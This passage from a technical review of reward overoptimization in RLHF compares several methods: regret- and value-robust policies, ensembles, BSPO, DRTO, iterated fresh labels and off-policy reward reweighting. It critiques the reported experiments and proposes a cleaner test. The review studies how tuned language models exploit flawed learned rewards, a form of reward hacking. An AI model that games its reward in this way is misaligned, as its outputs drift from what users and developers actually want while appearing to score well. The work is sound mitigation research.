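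One response to excessive caution is to minimize worst-case regret, as Wang and colleagues do. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible rewards. It therefore counts missed opportunities, which can make this approach less cautious than intended. With margins of twice the uncertainty, flattery could be worth anything from 0 to 2. On the training mix, the largest possible regret is then 0.84 for flattery, 1.36 for long answers and 1.50 for short ones, so minimizing it picks flattery. These numbers don't describe Wang and colleagues' method, which limits the adversary's total change to the rewards instead of giving each style its own range. If the developer knows that no style is worth more than 1, the largest regrets become 0.84, 0.36 and 0.50, and long answers win. Allowing type B to reach 70% raises the largest regret for long answers to 0.72, and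 short answers win instead.

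## What experiments show about overoptimization

Researchers usually test conservative methods by plotting a gold score against KL as optimization continues, but they use familiar prompts, so the results don't show how the methods perform under distribution shift. They usually test robust methods by changing the prompts or the preferences, but they report accuracy at only one stopping point, so readers can't tell whether quality rose and then fell.

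Comparing methods at only one stopping point can also make slow training look like robustness. Suppose two methods follow the same curve, with a gold score of $d(1-0.1d)$ at a distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the reference policy. The score peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$. After the same number of training steps, one method has reached $d=8$ and scores 1.6, while the other has only reached $d=3$ and scores 2.1. The slower method looks better, but the faster one would also have scored 2.1 if it had been stopped at $d=3$.

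Two studies fall partly outside this pattern. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) changed the preferences and measured a gold score, but only at one selected checkpoint per method. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tracked a gold score against KL over several rounds of fresh labels.

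| Study or method | What changed between training and test | Measure | Followed as optimization continued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | nothing | gold score | yes |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | nothing | scores from stronger evaluators | yes |
| χPO | nothing | win rate | at three training lengths |
| Wang and colleagues | nothing | gold score | yes |
| Wolf and colleagues | nothing | gold score | yes, in four rounds |
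| Fisch and colleagues | preferences | gold score | no |
| Mandal and colleagues | prompts | ranking accuracy | no |
| DRTO | prompts | accuracy of answers | no |
| WDPO and KLDPO | preferences | reward scores, benchmarks | barely |
| DPO-PRO | preferences | win rate | no |
| TPO | prompts and preferences | ranking accuracy | no |

### Protecting value or protecting regret

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in this table of methods for countering overoptimization. They mainly asked whether a cautious method should protect a policy's worst-case value or limit its worst-case regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy under the same reward.

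Suppose the scores of the possible replies to a prompt may be wrong by $\delta$ in total. As before, the adversary lowers a policy's value most by subtracting $\delta$ from its most likely reply, so the value-robust policy maximizes

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

To increase regret, the adversary instead adds $\delta$ to a reply that the policy rarely gives. A rival that always gives reply $i$ gains all of $\delta$, while the policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The regret-robust policy therefore minimizes

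$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The value penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, so it is the same whether the most likely reply has the best score or the worst. Regret depends on the ranking, because neglecting a high-scoring reply increases regret more than neglecting a low-scoring one. The table shows the solutions for three replies with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and $\delta=1.5$.

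| Objective | Probabilities | True value if the scores are right | True value if the first reply is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 53%, 40%, 7% | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Worst-case value | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-robust policy is at least as good as the value-robust one whenever the learned reward ranks the replies correctly, though in that case always giving the top-ranked reply is better than either. The last column shows that the regret-robust policy can protect slightly less than the value-robust one when the ranking is wrong.

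Neither formula contains the reference policy or the number of votes behind each score. As $\delta$ grows, both solutions approach a uniform distribution over every possible reply, so a language model would produce random text.

Their second analysis does account for the data, by allowing larger reward errors on responses that are rare in it. They argue that this analysis favors the regret-robust policy, because errors that affect all candidate policies equally cancel out. But it can also favor the value-robust policy. Suppose the best policy always gives a reply that makes up half the data. The bound on the value-robust policy's shortfall is then proportional to 1/0.5, or 2. The bound for the regret-robust policy also depends on every rival that some plausible reward would make best. If one of those rivals always gives a reply that makes up 1% of the data, the bound is proportional to 1/0.01,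 or 100. The regret-robust policy then loses the main advantage of pessimism, which is needing good data on only one good reply. A limit on how far policies may drift can exclude such rivals, and Wang and colleagues assume one in this analysis.

### Nine methods and one imperfect reward

The experiment tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on prompts from the HH data. The learned reward came from a model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold scorer. This reward model agreed with the gold scorer on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Every run lasted 300 updates, with 16 replies per prompt and at most 128 tokens per reply. No method had an explicit KL penalty. The table gives gains over the untuned model at the checkpoint with the highest gold score, averaged over five seeds.

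| Method | Gold gain | Learned-reward gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft bonus | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

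GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. InfoRM adds a penalty from a second reward model that compresses its input.

The best method's gold gain is 13% higher than GRPO's and 81% higher than the value-robust method's. Wang and colleagues attribute the value-robust result to excessive pessimism, but the measurements don't fit that explanation well. An overly cautious policy should stay close to its starting point and gain little learned reward. The value-robust policy moved as far as the best method's and gained as much learned reward, but less of that gain carried over to gold reward.

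It is also unclear how much of the winning result comes from regret. The algorithm adds a bonus to the learned reward, which is largest for replies that score well but that the current policy gives rarely. This discourages the policy from settling on a single reply. (A chi-squared penalty, by contrast, lowers the value of replies that are rare under the *reference* policy.) With $p_k$ for reply $k$'s share of the total probability of the $G$ sampled replies, the soft bonus is

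$$b_k=\delta G\,\frac{e_k}{\sum_l e_l/p_l},\qquad e_k=e^{(\hat r_k-\delta p_k)/\tau}.$$

A single very improbable reply makes the denominator huge and shrinks every bonus in the group. With 16 equally likely replies, equal scores and $\delta=40$, each bonus is 2.5. If one reply is a million times less likely than the others, the largest bonus is about 0.00004. Such differences are common in long text, since making each of 128 tokens 10% less probable gives a factor of about 700,000. Unless the code treats these groups specially, training on them is ordinary GRPO.

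The hard bonus avoids this problem by giving all of $\delta$ to one sampled reply, but it did worse than both PPO and GRPO. The winning version also increases $\delta$ as the policy's KL grows, whereas the value-robust baseline used a fixed $\delta$, so the difference of 0.64 between them is not due only to the choice between value and regret.

Tuning may also have favored the winning method. Wang and colleagues tried 20 settings of it and used the gold scorer to choose settings, but they list only one penalty strength for the ensemble. The ensemble's members were small models such as DistilBERT, each weaker than the single reward model that the other methods used. The ensemble's low score is therefore poor evidence against ensembles of models as good as that one.

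Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) seems closest in purpose to a coverage penalty. It gives a very low value to any token whose estimated probability under the preference data is below 1 in 10,000. However, a per-token threshold only loosely limits whole replies. A reply of 128 tokens, each with probability 1 in 1,000, passes even though the whole reply has probability $10^{-384}$. This may be why BSPO's best checkpoint was further from the starting model than GRPO's. The result is for one threshold in one setting, so BSPO could do better with another threshold or in another setting.

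The lack of a KL penalty matters less here because each method is scored at its best checkpoint, which amounts to ideal early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty achieved little more than early stopping does. But a developer without a gold scorer would need another way to find the best checkpoint.

Two further experiments varied the quality of the learned reward. Overoptimization was more severe when the reward agreed with the gold scorer on only 73.6% of pairs, and the methods finished with similar results when a larger reward model agreed on 95.2%. Caution therefore seems most useful when the reward is informative but clearly flawed, which fits the earlier evidence that conservative ensembles help most with weak reward models or noisy labels.

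The experiment provides no evidence about prompt shift, because both robust methods guard only against reward error and the 512 test prompts came from the same shuffled pool as the training prompts. The gold scorer is a reward model from the same DeBERTa family as the learned reward, so the two may share errors. I expect the advantage of 0.16 over GRPO to be much less certain for larger models and human judges.

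### Reward families and biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested pessimism about the reward when the preference data are misleading. They relabeled pairs of Reddit summaries with a gold reward model, which scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs that clearly differed in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Selecting pairs by which summary won creates a form of preference shift with a known size. A policy trained on the 20% set, for example, learns from labels that seem to come from raters who dislike length, although the gold reward mildly favors it.

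The method first fits an ordinary reward model. It then trains the policy so that its implicit reward gap between two responses matches the reward model's gap, using the same squared loss as REBEL but on stored pairs. This target is finite, whereas DPO can keep widening the margin indefinitely on a pair that has only one vote.

The pessimistic version uses a family $S$ of reward models and aims for

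$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in S}\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes the arbitrary constant in each reward model. In practice, each training step fits the policy to whichever reward model in the family it already matches best, and adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Up to a constant, that penalty is the supervised loss on the reference policy's responses, so it resembles the extra term in RPO.

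Fisch and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the best pessimistic policy is always optimal for a single member of the family, but the theorem needs a condition they don't state. Suppose one reward model scores short summaries 1 point higher than long ones, another does the reverse, and the reference policy writes each kind half the time. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for either model writes the higher-scoring kind 73% of the time, and its worst-case objective is −0.34. Leaving the reference policy unchanged gives 0, which is better. The theorem holds if the family also contains the averages of its members, a convexity condition that RPO also requires.

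The experiment used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When shorter summaries were preferred at least half the time, all three methods that matched a reward model beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version generally did best. When longer summaries were preferred more than 60% of the time, matching a single reward model worked best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without a reward model did not produce the same benefit, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the finite targets a reward model provides.

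The researchers also checked which of the five models the policy followed. When the data was biased toward short summaries, the policy often followed a model with the opposite bias. The five models therefore helped because they made different mistakes. To build such a set, the developer had to know that length was the problem. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no improvement.

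On helpful dialogue without an added bias, the five-model version won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%. All these results use checkpoints and settings chosen on validation data, with seven values of $\beta$ for each DPO variant. They show how well each method can perform when tuned well, but not how quickly quality falls if training continues.

### Reweighting the policy's own attempts

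*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* presents DRTO, a method meant to protect against both reward perturbations and distribution shift. It builds on RTO, a variant of PPO that adds a reward for each token based on how much more probable a DPO-trained model makes that token than the reference policy does. Within each batch, DRTO's adversary gives more weight to the policy's attempts with the highest PPO loss.

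Each attempt includes the policy's own response as well as the prompt, so this adversary can reduce the weight of overrated responses. A response with an inflated reward usually has a low loss, and attempts with low losses get less weight. With a chi-squared radius of 0.1 (without the factor of one half), an attempt whose loss is two standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0.37 instead of 1. The reweighting might slow overoptimization, but it reduces the weight of an excellent response with the same loss just as much, and it doesn't correct the inflated reward.

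Llama-3-8B was trained on 10,000 mathematics prompts and tested on questions with a different style or difficulty. The table gives percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), altered versions of those problems (GSM-Plus) and more varied questions (MathQA).

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.2 | 52.8 | 43.8 |
| PPO with the chi-squared worst case | 73.8 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
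| RTO | 73.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| DRTO, chi-squared radius 0.001 | 78.5 | 57.1 | 44.8 |
| DRTO, chi-squared radius 0.1 | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.9 |

DRTO gains 6.7 points over RTO on GSM8K, but 5.3 of those points appear at a radius of 0.001. That radius changes a typical attempt's weight by only about 3%, which is hardly enough to explain such a gain. Raising the radius a hundredfold adds just 1.4 points, and the same worst case did almost nothing for PPO. Much of the gain is therefore more likely to come from a difference between training runs, or some other difference between the RTO and DRTO setups, than from robustness. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would help settle this.

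When the researchers trained on GSM8K's own training problems, RTO scored 80.2% and the two versions of DRTO scored 80.1% and 79.8%, so DRTO lost almost no accuracy when there was no distribution shift. Accuracy on questions with known answers is a reliable measure of quality, but the researchers report it only at the end of training. They also show that the learned return rose most under the KL version of DRTO, but that increase alone could reflect either better answers or better exploitation of the reward.

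### Fresh labels

Collecting new votes on the tuned policy's responses directly addresses the response shift. Gao and colleagues extrapolated the benefit of doing this repeatedly, without testing it. Wolf and colleagues tested it with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions with the latest policy, used the gold reward model to choose the better answer in each pair, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight seeds.

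In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round restarted from the original policy. The improvements shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained. Gao's extrapolation also shows diminishing gains. The benefit of $k$ stages grows as $\log k$, so the second stage adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

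Collecting fresh votes and having more of them both helped. Training each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse, even though the first round had just as many. Pooling the votes from all rounds worked better still, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. An additional run with 4,000 votes on the original policy's responses could measure the value of freshness more exactly.

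Fresh labels did not restore a policy that had already deteriorated. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's outputs varied too little for further training to change it much. Restarting from the original policy avoided this problem but also discarded any real progress.

Wolf and colleagues also combined new votes with conservatism by scoring each response with the lowest reward from any round's model. With the larger reward models, this did nearly as well by the fourth round as training one model on all the votes, but it did not clearly beat it. Using the mean of the models' scores did about as well as using the latest model alone. If a developer can collect new votes, training one reward model on all the votes seems at least as effective as taking the lowest reward from several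 models.

### Reusing old labels for new responses

New votes are expensive, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to manage without them. The method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to produce:

$$w(x,y,y')=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

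Suppose quality improves with length up to 200 words and then declines, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Most of the original responses are short, so the fitted line slopes upward and training makes the responses too long. Reweighting then emphasizes the few long pairs in the data, where the shorter response usually won, so the line starts to slope downward.

Because the developer can compute both policies' probabilities and therefore knows exactly how the responses have shifted, there is no adversary here. The developer can't measure a shift in prompts in a comparable way until users start sending them.

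If the reward model is flexible enough to fit the true reward everywhere, weighting the comparisons doesn't help when data is plentiful and adds noise when it is scarce. The weights can also become extreme. For example, if the current policy makes both responses in a pair ten times more probable, that pair gets 100 times the weight, and the paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below one reduces the noise but corrects less of the shift. Weighting also can't correct for responses that nobody compared, because they have no votes to reweight.

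The paper reports better final policies than PPO and DPO for summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. This suggests that some overoptimization occurs because reward models use their limited capacity on the wrong responses, which neither penalizing uncertainty nor optimizing for the worst case over prompts would correct.

### Testing both kinds of caution together

None of these studies varies a reward penalty and a worst case over prompts separately in the same experiment. The stroke-trial comparison by Luong and colleagues came close, but it set both radii to zero together. DRTO uses a single adversary for both purposes, so its results can't separate their effects either.

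A direct test would train four policies: one with conservatism, one with distributional robustness, one with both, and one with neither. After tuning the KL coefficient separately for each policy, it would plot gold score against KL on both the training mix of prompts and a changed mix. The prompts would have to compete for the model's capacity, because otherwise robustness to the mix would have nothing to improve. The test could use little compute, since Wang and colleagues ran their later experiments on two GPUs each, and four policies with five seeds each would take 20 runs of that size.
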